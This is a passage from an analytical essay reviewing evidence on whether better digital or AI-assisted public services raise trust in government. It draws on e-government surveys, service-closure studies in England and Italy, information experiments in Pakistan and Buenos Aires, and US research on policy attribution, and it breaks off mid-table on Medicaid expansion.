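These results fit poorly with the reasoning behind the claim about AI. In the Canadian "value chain", services build trust in government entirely through client satisfaction. But people who went online had more confidence in the agency without being any happier with how it had treated them. If p is about zero, p × r and p × t are about zero too, so any gain in confidence must have come by the direct route, q.

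This may be because satisfaction concerns the last encounter, while confidence concerns the next one. A website that accepted a form once will probably accept another months later, but a helpful clerk may have retired by then. Digital services may therefore have an advantage in predictability that satisfaction ratings miss. Alternatively, people who already consider an agency reliable may be more willing to send it their details online. The model partly accounts for why people choose the digital channel, but a one-off survey can't rule out this explanation.

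Users' expectations may explain why satisfaction did not rise. With the weights from the earlier benefits-office example, if a website performs one point better than the counter but its users expected it to be two points better, the change in satisfaction is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × (1 − 2)) = 0.

The result for trust in the federal government is the one politicians would care about, but a sample of 787 can miss a small effect. Suppose respondents scored their trust from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and half of them had gone online. The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a point between the two groups. If going online had raised trust by a whole point, the study would almost certainly have found it. But in the invented chain at the start, a large improvement in a service raised trust in the national government by only 0.15 points. An 80% chance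 of detecting a difference that small would have required about 8,700 people.

So the study is good evidence that moving services online does not greatly increase general trust, but only weak evidence against a small gain. It also covers services as they were more than fifteen years ago. Morgeson and colleagues wrote that e-government does not "yet" lead to greater satisfaction, and considered whether it might help rebuild trust in future.

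### What the satisfaction index counts as trust

*Citizen Satisfaction with Federal Government Improves*, a December 2008 press release from the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), reported that people who were satisfied with one agency also tended to trust the government as a whole more. Claes Fornell, the professor who headed the index, said its research showed that the quality of public services "has a direct impact on trust".

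Both findings can be true, though they come from the same survey programme. The release is about the link between satisfaction and trust, the arrow t in the simplified model. *Misplaced Trust?* is about the link between going online and trust, which is s + (p × t). If satisfied people trust the federal government more, but going online doesn't make people more satisfied, then t is positive and p is zero, so going online doesn't affect trust through satisfaction.

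A minister who buys a chatbot is changing how people reach a service. The correlation between satisfaction and trust will help only if the chatbot also makes people more satisfied, a step that failed in the 2011 study.

The release does not give the size of the correlation, and Fornell's phrase "direct impact" is a causal interpretation of it. Larry Freed, whose company sponsored the e-government part of the index, described spending on federal online services as "an investment in trust", a claim he had an obvious interest in making.

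Still, some of the scores in the release suggest that online services please people. On a scale of 0 to 100, filing taxes electronically scored 78 and filing on paper scored 54. The release describes this as a 31% lead, but 78 is 44% higher than 54, and 31% is how far paper falls short of electronic filing. The gap is not adjusted for differences between the two groups, and people who filed electronically in 2008 may have had simpler returns and been more comfortable with computers. *Misplaced Trust?* covered users of federal services in general and took account of why people go online, so it could well find no gain in satisfaction even though electronic filers were much happier than paper filers.

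People's opinions of a government website can be much better than their opinions of the agency that runs it. Three of the Social Security Administration's websites scored between 87 and 90, among the best in the federal government, while the agency as a whole scored 73. Website users and the agency's other clients are different groups, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of 14 to 17 points makes it unlikely that satisfaction with the websites fully carries over to the agency. If much of it doesn't carry over within one organisation, even less probably carries over to the White House.

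The federal index rose by about one point that year, or 1.6%, to 68.9. Fornell remarked that approval of Congress and the president was at or near record lows at the time. The country was in a financial crisis, and such a small gain in satisfaction could not have offset the fall in approval. This suggests that a gain of that size matters little when the news is bad.

The index's measure of trust makes the findings harder to interpret. ACSI measures "citizen trust" by asking whether users would recommend the agency's services to others and whether they are confident that they can rely on the agency in future. Both questions are about the agency, and they resemble a business's measure of customer loyalty. Unlike a bank's customers, a pensioner cannot take her Social Security claim to a competitor, so she may be confident of relying on the agency mainly because she has to.

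However, ACSI (2023) calls the outcome of its model "citizen trust in government". ACSI interviewed 847 users, whom it chose at random and contacted by email. In its model, expectations and perceived quality determine satisfaction, which then determines complaints and trust. If ACSI still uses the two-indicator measure of trust, "satisfaction raises trust in government" means that people who liked a service would recommend it. That is unsurprising, and it is not evidence about trust in parliaments or presidents.

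ACSI calls this a "cause-and-effect" model, but the survey does not establish the direction of causation. If the model includes only satisfaction and trust, both measured in standard deviations, the estimated effect of satisfaction on trust is identical to that of trust on satisfaction.

### Evidence from Seoul, Australia and New Zealand

Researchers outside the United States have used still other measures. *Comparing the Effects of E-Government and Social Media Use* (Porumbescu, 2016) analyses a 2012 survey of 1,100 citizens of Seoul. Its outcome is perceived trustworthiness, or people's judgement of whether the government deserves their trust.

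Porumbescu expected, unusually for this literature, that people who relied more on government websites for information would think the government less trustworthy, and that people who made more use of its social media accounts would think it more trustworthy. Most advocates of e-government would predict a gain from both. Websites could reduce trust because someone who goes to a city's website for information may read the budget, the inspection reports and the minutes of a meeting that went badly. Someone who only renews a parking permit there sees none of this, but surveys that don't record what people did on the site count both as "users of e-government".

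AI assistants could widen that difference or narrow it. GOV.UK Chat answers questions using published guidance, which tells people what to do and rarely gives them reason to think worse of the government. An assistant that could answer questions about hospital inspections or public contracts would serve democracy better in some ways, but it might well lower trust in a government with something to hide.

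In Australia and New Zealand, researchers asked people how much they trusted the government and how much they trusted various aspects of its electronic services. The two were not correlated, but people who trusted the government were more likely to support spending on e-government.

The missing correlation is easy to understand. A person can think the cabinet dishonest and still enter a card number on the tax office's website, because politicians don't run its payment system. But it counts against the claim about AI, which assumes that people who think well of a service will come to think better of the government. If many did, people who trusted the electronic services should have trusted the government more. The absence of a correlation is also harder to explain away than a positive one would be, because generally trusting people should give high answers to both questions, which would push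 the correlation up.

Trust in government is associated with support for spending on digital services. If the trust causes the support, the governments that most need to regain trust will find it hardest to fund the technology meant to regain it.

### Why comparing countries cannot settle the matter

Some researchers compare countries instead of individuals, which is practical because international organisations publish e-government rankings and large surveys measure trust in many countries. One study of 140 countries, which treated trust as the cause and e-government as the result, found that trust affects e-government use even after allowing for economic development. It used ethnic and religious diversity as its measure of trust, assuming that more diverse societies are less trusting. Its result therefore depends on the makeup of each country's population, not on what people there said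 about their government.

Even with a better measure, country averages can be misleading about individuals, and drawing conclusions about individuals from them is known as the ecological fallacy. In an invented example, people who use services online trust the government less than non-users do in each of three countries, yet average trust is highest in the country where the most people use them.

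| Country | Adults who use services online | Users' trust (0 to 10) | Non-users' trust | Average trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| B | 50% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| C | 80% | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

In all three countries, online users trust the government 1 point less than non-users do. Yet across the national figures, trust rises by 1.2 points for every 30 percentage points of online use. A researcher who has only those figures could extend the trend from 0% to 100% and wrongly conclude that users trust the government 4 points more than non-users. The national pattern could appear because country C is richer and better governed than A, so it both builds good websites and earns more trust from everybody, including people who never go online.

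Comparing individuals can also mislead. If digital services improved everyone's opinion of the state, including that of non-users who heard about them from relatives, a comparison of users and non-users within one country would miss the gain, while a comparison of countries might detect it. National figures are a legitimate way to study nations, but they can't show whether the people who used a service changed their minds.

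It helps to combine official statistics with surveys of individuals. *How does e-government development affect public trust in the government in China?* (2026) uses official yearbooks and the 2016, 2018 and 2020 rounds of the China Family Panel Studies, a survey that returns to the same families. Researchers can use such data to test whether an individual's trust rose as e-government developed, which rules out fixed differences between people as an explanation. But other things also change between rounds. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, COVID-19 could have changed both people's opinion of the government and their use of government apps.

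### Trust in a website, an agency and a government

Reviewers of this literature have had to distinguish between the different things people are trusting. Lai and Marques (2024), in *Aspects that constitute citizens’ trust in e-government*, identified 26 factors and sorted them into six categories, including trust in government, the internet and technology, e-government, and intermediaries. A person might trust any of these without trusting the others.

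Sorting the studies above in a similar way removes much of the disagreement among them. The rows below run from the object nearest the user to the one furthest away.

| What people trust | What researchers related it to | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electronic services (Australia and New Zealand) | Trust in government | No correlation |
| The agency used (Morgeson and colleagues) | Going online | Possible gain in confidence |
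| Local government (Tolbert and Mossberger) | Using its website | Positive |
| Federal government (Morgeson and colleagues) | Going online | No correlation |
| Government (Welch and Hinnant) | Satisfaction with transparency and interactivity | Positive |
| Government as a whole (ACSI) | Satisfaction with one agency | Positive |

Studies of online services find that using a digital channel is associated with more confidence in the agency and more trust in local government, but not with more trust in the federal government. This is what one would expect if people gave less credit to institutions further removed from the service. The optimistic findings about local websites and the pessimistic ones about the federal government don't conflict, because they concern different institutions.

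The table omits the civil service, which lies between the agency and the politicians. The closest evidence on it is the OECD's comparison of recent users with other people, which showed a trust gap in Japan and Korea but not in Germany.

Distance doesn't explain the last two rows, where satisfaction goes with trust in government as a whole, even though using the online channel did not in the fourth row. Part of the explanation is that using a channel is different from having a satisfying experience, as arrows p and t showed. Another part may be that the questions about satisfaction and trust both ask for judgements, which cheerful or loyal respondents tend to make generously, whereas using a website is a behaviour.

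That leaves the correlation between satisfaction and general trust as the most hopeful finding in the e-government literature, but also the one with the most competing explanations. *Connecting the dots between the customer experience and trust in government* suggests that the link may be weak. It comes from the Partnership for Public Service, an American non-profit that campaigns for a more effective federal government and so has reason to want better service to produce trust. The Partnership reports that many people who have good experiences with government still distrust it. Only 35% of its recent respondents said they trusted government, and 42% thought government had a positive effect on the country.

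The Partnership for Public Service concluded that improving people's experience may stop trust from falling further, but it could not say definitively that this would produce a large and lasting rise on its own. It also found that bad experiences seem to affect trust more than good ones. If so, even an entirely causal correlation could mislead a minister, because much of it might come from people whom a service had let down. Preventing bad experiences could then raise trust more than speeding up service for people who were already content.

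## Whether good service causes trust, or trust colours the rating

Suppose a woman rates her doctor's surgery 9 out of 10 and her trust in the government 8. Good treatment at the surgery may have raised her trust in the government that funds it. Or she may already have trusted the government, perhaps because she voted for it, and so forgiven the surgery for a forty-minute wait. Or she may give high scores to most things. A one-off survey, like most of those on e-government, can't show which explanation is right because her scores would be the same in each case.

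The difference matters to a minister deciding whether to buy AI for public services. If a good surgery raised a patient's trust in the government, a better one should raise it further. If her trust raised her rating of the surgery, or her cheerfulness raised both, improving the surgery will not raise her trust.

### Three countries with the same correlation

Imagine three countries in which people who are one point more satisfied with public services trust the government 0.4 points more. In the first, service really does cause trust:

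Trust = 0.4 × Satisfaction + other influences

In the second, services have no effect on trust, but trust colours the ratings:

Satisfaction = 0.5 × Trust + other influences

The slope of a straight line fitted to the survey answers equals the covariance of the two scores (how much they vary together) divided by the variance of satisfaction (how much it varies). If trust and the other influences on satisfaction each have a variance of V, the slope is 0.5V ÷ (0.25V + V) = 0.4, the same as in the first country.

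In the third country, neither causes the other, and a general mood drives both:

Satisfaction = Mood + other influences

Trust = 0.8 × Mood + other influences

If mood and the other influences on satisfaction again each have a variance of V, the slope is 0.8V ÷ (V + V), which is also 0.4. An AI system that made everyone one point more satisfied would raise trust by 0.4 points in the first country but would not change it in the other two.

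In most countries, the effect probably runs both ways. Suppose each point of satisfaction adds 0.2 to trust, each point of trust adds 0.3 to satisfaction, and the other influences on each vary equally. In a survey, people who are one point more satisfied would then report, on average, (0.3 + 0.2) ÷ (0.3² + 1), or about 0.46, points more trust. That is more than twice the gain in trust a minister could expect from raising satisfaction by one point.

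The three explanations do make different predictions once something changes.

| Event | Service raises trust | Trust raises ratings | A third factor raises both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A service improves while politics stays the same | Ratings and trust both rise | Ratings rise, trust does not | Ratings rise, trust does not |
| A new government takes office while services stay the same | Ratings stay the same | Ratings rise among its supporters and fall among its opponents | Both shift if the factor is partisanship, but not if it is temperament |
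| Researchers compare only people with the same politics and mood | The correlation survives | The correlation survives | The correlation shrinks or disappears |

The last row shows why adding control variables isn't enough. Controls can remove the effect of a third factor that researchers have measured, as when the OECD held support for the government constant, but they don't show whether the remaining link comes from service affecting trust or trust affecting the rating.

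### Ratings that follow politics

The public administration scholars Van de Walle and Bouckaert, in *Public service performance and trust in government*, call the reasoning behind models such as Canada's "value chain" the "micro-performance" hypothesis. They set out five other ways service and trust might be related. In one, people's general view of government shapes what they think of each agency. In a "culture of distrust", complaining about government is a social norm that people follow whatever the government has done for them.

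Van de Walle and Bouckaert illustrate this with a story from a Belgian politician, who met an old man in Antwerp beside a newly renovated square and social housing. The man complained at length and concluded that the government "never" did anything for people like him. His complaint could reflect a culture of distrust, but he may also have been accurately remembering years of neglect, since the politician admitted that the neighbourhood had waited a long time for the work.

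The stronger evidence comes from the survey research they review. Stipak found that people's opinions of particular urban services rested partly on their general evaluations, perhaps because they knew little about the services. The Canadian Centre for Management Development found that general attitudes to government affect how people perceive service quality, an awkward result for the managers who promoted the value chain. Klingemann disagreed that people lump institutions together under a stereotype. In his view, institutions get similar scores because they perform similarly.

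How much stereotypes affect a rating seems to depend on the question. Goodsell found that Americans' hostility to government largely disappeared when surveys asked about something concrete. Parents praise their own child's school but doubt the school system, and Americans like their own member of Congress more than Congress. Van de Walle and Bouckaert infer that people answer broad questions from stereotypes and specific ones from experience. If they are right, trust should influence ratings most when surveys ask about "government services" in general and least when users rate the answer on their screen. The correlation between satisfaction and trust in government also comes from the broad surveys, so stereotypes may explain some of it.

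Events unrelated to services can also change opinion. American attitudes to public administration became much more positive after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If the partisan explanation is right, a rise in trust across a change of government, like the one in Britain between 2023 and 2025, comes from the winners' supporters. National averages can't confirm this, because gains and losses may cancel out. If 40% of people gain 1.5 points of trust after an election and 60% lose 1 point, the average does not change.

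*How voters evaluate public services*, a Durham University thesis on the National Health Service (NHS) in England, finds that partisanship affects voters' ratings but does not erase the effect of actual performance. Voters rated the NHS more highly when its national and local results were better, and recent users were more satisfied. Yet people who lived near hospitals that the NHS planned to downgrade did not change their opinions when the plans came out. The thesis concludes that voters respond when they get a steady flow of credible information. These findings support the link from performance to satisfaction and rule out the extreme case in which ratings reflect only partisanship, but they leave open whether satisfaction then raises trust.

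Bouckaert and Van de Walle (2007) later argued that the causal link between performance and trust does not run only one way. In their earlier article, they had also suggested that people find it hard to trust a government whose services fail, but that services that work do not necessarily win their trust. Good service would then build trust only in combination with other conditions. If so, researchers should find that taking a service away damages trust, even in places where improving it would do little to raise trust.

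### Taking a service away

To identify causes, researchers need a change in a service that residents' own attitudes did not bring about. Closures and reforms sometimes provide one. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in opinion in places that lost a service with the change elsewhere over the same period. If satisfaction falls from 70% to 64% where a surgery closed and from 72% to 70% where none did, the estimated effect of the closure is −6 − (−2) = −4 percentage points. The method removes fixed differences between places, including a lasting tendency to rate government poorly. It assumes that, without the closure, opinion would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

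In a 2024 working paper, *Public Service Delivery and Support for the Populist Right*, Dickson, Hobolt and colleagues applied a version of this method to GP (family doctor) practices in England, through which most people reach the rest of the NHS. Nearly 1,700 practices, almost a quarter of the total, have closed since 2013. The researchers first looked at practices that had to absorb patients from a closed practice in the same postcode. Over the next five years, the share of patients there who called their overall experience "very good" fell by about 3 to 5 percentage points, and the share who found making an appointment "very poor" rose by 1 to 1.5 points. Ratings had been fairly stable before the closures and dropped almost at once, which is hard to explain by a stereotype of government.

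Dickson and colleagues then looked at voting intentions in two surveys that question the same people repeatedly. After a closure, support rose for parties of the populist right, such as the UK Independence Party (UKIP) and Reform UK. People also became more likely to say that they might one day vote for UKIP, but no more likely to say this about Labour, the party voters traditionally associate with the NHS.

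Some practices close because they can't replace staff, and others because they fail inspections. An area that can't attract doctors may also be declining in other ways that push voters to the populist right. To reduce the risk of mistaking that decline for the effect of a closure, the researchers compared areas that had lost a practice with similar areas that had not yet lost one. In a further analysis, they matched people on education, income and local migration. This showed the same pattern, with an estimated peak of 6 points, but the margins of error were wide and the effect was statistically significant in only a few periods.

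Cremaschi, Rettl and colleagues (2024), in *Geographies of discontent*, studied a change that residents had even less to do with. A 2010 Italian law required municipalities with fewer than 5,000 residents, or 3,000 in the mountains, to run ten basic services jointly with others, from waste collection to social services. They had to pool at least three by January 2013 and the rest by the end of 2014. Because population determined which towns had to comply, distrustful towns could not have brought the reform on themselves. The model is

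Far-right vote share = β × Affected + town effect + year effect + error

where "Affected" is 1 for a town under the threshold in elections after the reform and 0 otherwise. The town effect absorbs whatever is permanently different about a place, the year effect absorbs national swings, and β is the effect of the reform.

Services did get worse by the official measures. After matching each affected town with a similar unaffected one, the researchers estimated falls of 0.20 standard deviations for local police, 0.16 for public registries and 0.08 for waste collection. The measures are crude. The police measure counts sanctions such as fines, so a town's score would fall if its officers stopped issuing them, though some drivers might not consider that worse service.

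| Study and method | Estimated change in support for the populist or far right |
| --- | --- |
| England, panel of about 50,000 households | About +1 percentage point |
| England, election panel of 3,255 people | +2 to +4 |
| Italy, all affected towns against all others | +1.5 |
| Italy, mountain towns only | +0.9 |
| Italy, towns matched with similar towns | +0.4 |
| Italy, comparison group weighted to fit earlier elections | +1.4 |

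The Italian estimate of 1.5 is the least reliable. Outside the mountains, far-right support in small towns was already moving differently before the reform, which violates the assumption of parallel trends. Every alternative estimate is still positive. The far-right vote averaged 17.6% over the five elections. Fregoni and Leonardi (2025), in *A map of discontent*, also find higher populist vote shares in Italian municipalities affected by hospital closures, so the pattern is not limited to the 2010 law.

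Voting for the far right isn't the same as losing trust, though. The English paper's argument depends on trust, but its outcomes are patient ratings and votes. Someone who already distrusted every party might start voting for one that blames immigrants for the queue at the surgery. This would fit the larger effects of closures in areas with more immigration. It would also fit the change in Italy, where far-right parties wrote more about public services in their manifestos after the reform and tied them to immigration.

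Cremaschi and colleagues did examine trust in parties and parliament, and found no evidence that the reform lowered it. This is only weak evidence that trust in representative institutions survives a noticeable loss of service, a finding that would matter for the claim about AI. The survey model they describe compares answers from 2001 with answers from 2011, but towns did not have to pool any services until 2013, so most residents had yet to experience the decline that might have lowered their trust.

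The same timing casts doubt on a finding that the researchers do rely on. In the same survey data, worries about immigration eased in unaffected towns between 2001 and 2011 but not in affected ones. The researchers suggest that attitudes can shift sooner than votes. But attitudes in small and larger towns may also have diverged over that decade for reasons unrelated to the law, and nobody can check this with only one survey before the reform and one after.

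### Telling people that a service works

Other researchers keep the service the same and randomly vary what people are told about it. This removes almost all reverse causation, because random assignment can't depend on anyone's trust in government.

*Trust in State and Nonstate Actors* (Acemoglu, Cheema and colleagues, 2020) examines rural Punjab in Pakistan, where villagers can take a dispute to a state court or to a panchayat, an informal council of elders. The courts were slow, and villagers estimated that a theft case costing 1,000 rupees to settle before the council would cost about 23,000 in court. On a scale of 0 to 10, they rated their likelihood of using the courts at 4 and the councils at 6.5.

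The researchers told people, truthfully, that a new policy in the nearby district of Multan had resolved 6,000 pending cases in two months and cut the backlog by 20%, and that their own district had now adopted it. Only 2% had heard this before. Each person answered questions and played two games for money both before and after the news. In one game, the player divided 250 rupees between himself and a fund that would help other people use the courts, then did the same with a separate 250 rupees for the councils. In the other, he invested in a complainant's case, and his return depended on how well the court or council dealt with it. Players could earn up to one and a half days' wages, so overstating their trust in the courts could cost them money.

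After the news, people gave about 15% more to the state in these games and about 10% less to the councils, although they had learned nothing new about the councils. They also reported more trust in the courts and less in the councils. Acemoglu and colleagues surveyed more than 3,800 people over two rounds, so chance is unlikely to explain the results.

Participants might have given more to please the interviewer. To test this, the researchers told some participants only that the interviewer personally liked the state system, and their allocations did not change significantly. The results also did not differ when nobody could see an individual's choice. Participants reacted more strongly when the news came from a broadcaster they considered more credible, as one would expect if the information itself was changing their minds.

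Acemoglu and colleagues prefer an explanation in which better service raises trust and trust also affects how people rate the service. People who expect to use an institution have a reason to think well of it, and thinking well of it makes them more willing to use it. Good news about courts can therefore lead people to use and trust them more, with each increase reinforcing the other, while the reverse happens to the councils.

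This is the best evidence that news of a better service can raise trust, but its scope is narrow. Trust rose mostly in the courts, the institution that had improved, with only slight signs of better opinions of state hospitals. Opinions of the courts had a lot of room to rise. The researchers also measured trust only minutes after sharing the good news.

After taking office, the mayor of Buenos Aires published a list of promises, such as building eight educational centres, and the city government reported on its progress. *Transparency and trust in government* (Alessandro, Cardinale Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2021) found that residents who read that the government was exceeding its promises trusted it more than residents who read that it was falling short of them. The Inter-American Development Bank's *A Tip to Increase Trust in Government* reports that 1,999 residents took part between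 December 2017 and January 2018, and that a message stressing empathy worked no better than one stressing efficiency. The good and bad news both came from the government's own reports, so openness alone did not produce the trust.

Otálvaro-Ramírez, Scartascini and Streb (2025), in *Transparency and Government Reputation*, ran an experiment in the same city with a control group that received no information. Hearing about the promises raised trust in the city government by about 0.1 standard deviations. On a scale of 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2.5, that would be a quarter of a point. Adding evidence that the government was keeping the promises seemed to raise trust slightly more, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

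The whole gain came from people who had vaguely heard of the promises. Those who already knew them well learned nothing new, and those who had never heard of them, who also trusted the government least, did not respond. Otálvaro-Ramírez and colleagues suggest that such people react "to deeds, not words", but the group was small and the experiment did not test their response to deeds. The earlier study found effects more than twice as large among people new to the information. Both findings could be right if the "new" people in that study included many who had vaguely heard of the promises. Two researchers who led the work were employed by the city government when it began, so they had an interest in finding that its transparency policy worked.

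### What this implies for improvement

None of these studies measures the same people's trust in government before and after a service improves. The English and Italian studies cover the loss of services, and the Pakistani and Argentine ones cover the effect of news about services.

In England, a surgery closure cut "very good" ratings at neighbouring practices by about 4 points, and in the more precise of the two surveys, support for the populist right rose by about 1 point. If gains worked like losses, an AI booking system that raised "very good" ratings by 2 points might reduce that support by half a point. This is a rough upper limit. It assumes that closures affect votes only through ratings, which is doubtful, because a patient can resent a longer bus journey without rating the doctor lower. Gains also probably have less effect than losses, because fewer people notice a quicker appointment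 than a closed surgery, and bad experiences seem to weigh more heavily than good ones.

The information experiments suggest a different limit, which is how many people the news reaches. Interviewers gave the news to every participant in the treated group, but more than 40% of participants in the first Buenos Aires study had never seen the city government's website or heard of its commitments. If a campaign reached one adult in five and raised their trust by 0.25 points, average trust across the city would rise by 0.05 points.

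Governments rarely introduce a digital service everywhere at once. A district-by-district rollout would allow the same comparison as the English closures, except that residents would gain a service instead of losing one. Researchers would only need to have asked residents about trust beforehand.

### How long a change in trust lasts

Even if good service is shown to raise trust, the gain may fade. Van Alebeek, van der Meer and Hakhverdian (2026), in *Stable or variable distrust?*, use fifteen waves of Dutch survey data to separate a person's level of trust from its long-term variability and its short-term variation. Two people can both average 5 out of 10 over a decade, one by answering 5 every time and the other by swinging between 3 and 7. They would look identical in a single survey taken when both answered 5, but a good experience at the benefits office might raise only the second person's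 trust, and a scandal the next month might lower it again.

Panel data can show how much of the difference in trust between people lasts. In a simple model, each person's trust is the sum of a personal level that never changes and a passing part that halves every year. If, to use invented numbers, the lasting part has a variance of 4 and the passing part 2.25, the correlation between people's scores one year apart is (4 + 2.25 × 0.5) ÷ 6.25 = 0.82. Five years apart it is 0.65, and it never falls below 0.64. If all trust were passing, the correlation would drop from 0.5 after one year to about 0.03 after five.

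A high correlation between people's trust scores many years apart is usually discouraging for a minister hoping to rebuild trust, because it suggests that people settle into a level of trust and return to it. But it doesn't prove that trust can't change. If a reform permanently raised everybody's trust by one point, the correlation would stay the same because the differences between people would not change. Researchers also have to look at the average level of trust, and at whether people who used the improved service stayed above their old level when others did not.

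How often people use the service also matters. Suppose a good encounter raises trust in the government by 0.3 points and half of the remaining gain fades each year. For someone who has a good encounter with the tax office every year, the total gain approaches 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 + …, or 0.6 points. That is the most favourable case, since it assumes that the tenth smooth tax return raises trust as much as the first. Someone who renews a passport once every ten years has less than 0.001 points left by the next renewal.

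## Who gets the credit for a better service

Whether a better service improves people's opinion of the state depends on attribution, meaning whom they hold responsible for good or bad service. If the tax office corrects a mistake before a taxpayer notices it, she has no reason to think better of the office. If a private company's app corrects it, she may think better of the company rather than the state.

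The political scientist Paul Pierson proposed that a policy changes how people think and act politically only if they notice a result and can trace it to something the government did. Drivers notice a new bridge, for example, but they can't give anyone credit for it if they don't know who paid for it.

### The submerged state

In *Reconstituting the Submerged State*, the political scientist Suzanne Mettler (2010) gave the name "submerged state" to American federal policies that subsidise the activities of companies and individuals, and that most citizens know little about. Many work through the tax code. For example, a homeowner who deducts mortgage interest from her taxable income gets a smaller tax bill instead of a cheque, though either would cost the government money.

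In 2008, Mettler surveyed 1,000 Americans, plus extra samples of 200 young people and 200 people on low incomes. When first asked whether they had ever used a "government social program", 57% said no. Interviewers then asked about 21 specific policies. Mettler and Koch (2012), in *Who Says They Have Ever Used A Government Social Program?*, report that about 95% of those who had said no had used at least one of these policies, and that 58% had used four or more.

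The share who said no varied greatly between programmes, as the figures in Good Authority's *The invisible American welfare state* (2011) show.

| Programme | Users who said they had never used a government social programme |
| --- | --- |
| Tax-free education savings accounts | 64.3% |
| Mortgage interest deduction | 60.0% |
| Student loans | 53.3% |
| Earned income tax credit (for low-paid workers) | 47.1% |
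| Social Security pensions | 44.1% |
| Unemployment insurance | 43.0% |
| Medicare | 39.8% |
| Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) | 27.8% |
| Food stamps | 25.4% |

Mettler and Koch infer that people recognise a programme as the government's when they have to deal with officials often and at length to get it. The government's role is easier to miss in programmes that run automatically or need only one application. Income explains some of the pattern, because the best-recognised programmes serve the poor. But the earned income tax credit also goes to people on low incomes, and nearly half of its users said they had never used a government social programme.

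Mettler and Koch used a two-stage model, like those in the e-government studies, to separate the effect of the programmes from the effect of who uses them. Using hidden benefits still made people more likely to answer "no". The method assumes that income affects the answer only through the benefits people use. This is doubtful, since a wealthy person may simply take "social program" to mean something for the poor.

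Reactions to the wording also varied with ideology. Among people with the same history of benefits, the probability of saying yes was 0.31 for the most conservative and 0.54 for the most liberal. So the 57% includes some people who knew where the money came from and disliked the label. A pensioner may know that the government pays him and still say no because he thinks he earned the money, and he probably doesn't feel much gratitude to the state either.

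Mettler blames policy design for this, not the public. In *Invisibility and Policy Design*, she rejects the idea that her figures show people are stupid.

### Services that leave nothing to remember

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American states kept people on Medicaid without making them renew their claims. This made the service very easy for claimants, but official enrolment increasingly exceeded the number of people who knew they were enrolled, according to *US Coverage Changes During Medicaid Unwinding in 2023*. Some told survey interviewers they had no insurance while they were on Medicaid. *Survey-Reported Coverage in 2019-2022 and Implications for Unwinding Medicaid Continuous Eligibility* notes that some appeared not to understand that their cover had lasted more than two years.

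Much of what AI could do for claimants is remove forms, calls and visits, but these are also when people notice that the government is doing something for them. The least burdensome services may therefore earn the government the least credit, which would weaken the case that AI-improved services can rebuild trust.

Keeping the forms for that reason would be a mistake. Food stamp users know they are dealing with the government, but some may resent it, and recognizing the government's role is only the first condition for giving it credit. A department could instead write to tell a claimant that it has renewed her award, how much the award is worth and that she doesn't need to do anything. The message would give her something to remember without giving her any work.

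A little evidence links recognition to warmer attitudes. In the 2008 survey, people who had used visible programmes were more likely than users of hidden ones to say they paid their fair share of taxes, according to the Los Angeles Times (2011). But users of hidden benefits tend to have higher incomes, and may pay more tax and resent it more, whatever they think of their benefits.

### Companies, governors and parties

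Sometimes people notice a benefit but credit someone other than the government. Shepard and Wallace (2026), in *Understanding Medicaid Managed Care*, report that more than three quarters of Medicaid's 75 million or so members get their care through private insurers. A patient whose insurer arranges her treatment could easily think of the insurer first. Still, Medicaid was among the best-recognised programmes in Mettler's survey, so private delivery doesn't necessarily hide the government's role completely when people have to apply to a public agency for the benefit.

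Better evidence comes from President Biden's Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidised clean energy through tax credits and private investment. In one year about 3.4 million families claimed its credits for improvements such as solar panels and heat pumps, yet about four in ten registered voters had heard "nothing at all" about the law, according to Grist.

Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, matched survey answers to the locations of new plants. People who lived nearer to a plant were more likely to have noticed it but no more likely to credit the Biden administration. The public thought governors were most responsible. The researchers also found, from public statements about the projects, that governors claimed credit more often than the White House, while companies thanked politicians at every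 level. The Center for Political Studies' *Voters credit governors, not Biden White House, for clean energy projects* adds that White House messages peaked soon after the laws passed and then faded, while governors kept celebrating the projects.

These people noticed the benefit but didn't trace it to Washington. Whether voters miss a benefit or credit the wrong official hardly matters to a president seeking re-election, but it matters for trust in government, because a governor is part of government too. If residents think better of their governor because of a factory that federal money paid for, a public institution has still gained something, though it isn't the one that earned the credit.

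Party loyalty also affects who gets credit. DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* reports that around half of Republicans and 81% of Democrats thought green projects were economically good for their communities. Some of that gap may come from where each party's supporters live, but much of it probably reflects what they think of the party behind the projects. Mettler and Koch found a similar pattern for ideology, though party identification made no significant difference to whether people acknowledged using a programme.

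If a government's supporters credit it for a better service and its opponents don't, trust rises only among people who already trust it. Suppose 40% of voters support the government and score their trust in it at 7, while the other 60% score it at 3. If a better service adds half a point among supporters and nothing among the rest, average trust rises by 0.2 points. But the share who answer 6 or more stays at 40%, and the people whose trust the government hoped to rebuild trust it no more than before.

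A government can try to claim the credit more loudly, but this can make the policy less likely to last. Gazmararian discussed this trade-off with Heatmap, a climate news site. A benefit with the president's name on it is easier to trace, but it is also a more attractive target for the next president.

### What free health insurance did to politics

Researchers call the effect of a policy on later political attitudes and behaviour "policy feedback". The expansion of Medicaid is a good case for studying it because the benefit was large and a court ruling unexpectedly created a comparison group. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health law, was supposed to extend Medicaid to nearly all adults with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty line, but in 2012 the Supreme Court let states refuse, and many did.

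Clinton and Sances (2018), in *The Politics of Policy*, compared counties within 100 miles of a border between a state that expanded Medicaid in 2014 and one that didn't. They also compared counties with high and low shares of eligible adults, because they expected any effect to be greatest where many residents had become eligible. Expansion reduced the proportion of working-age adults without insurance by about ten percentage points in the high-share counties and three or four in the low-share counties.

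The table shows the extra effect of expansion on political participation in high-eligibility counties, after controlling for factors such as race, education, income and the contests on the ballot. The last column shows the range of values the data support.

| Outcome | Effect, in percentage points | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered to vote, 2014 | +2.7 | 0.5 to 4.9 |
| Registered to vote, 2016 | +3.9 | 1.7 to 6.1 |
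| Voted, 2014 | +2.4 | −0.6 to 5.1 |
| Voted, 2016 | −0.2 | −1.3 to 1.0 |

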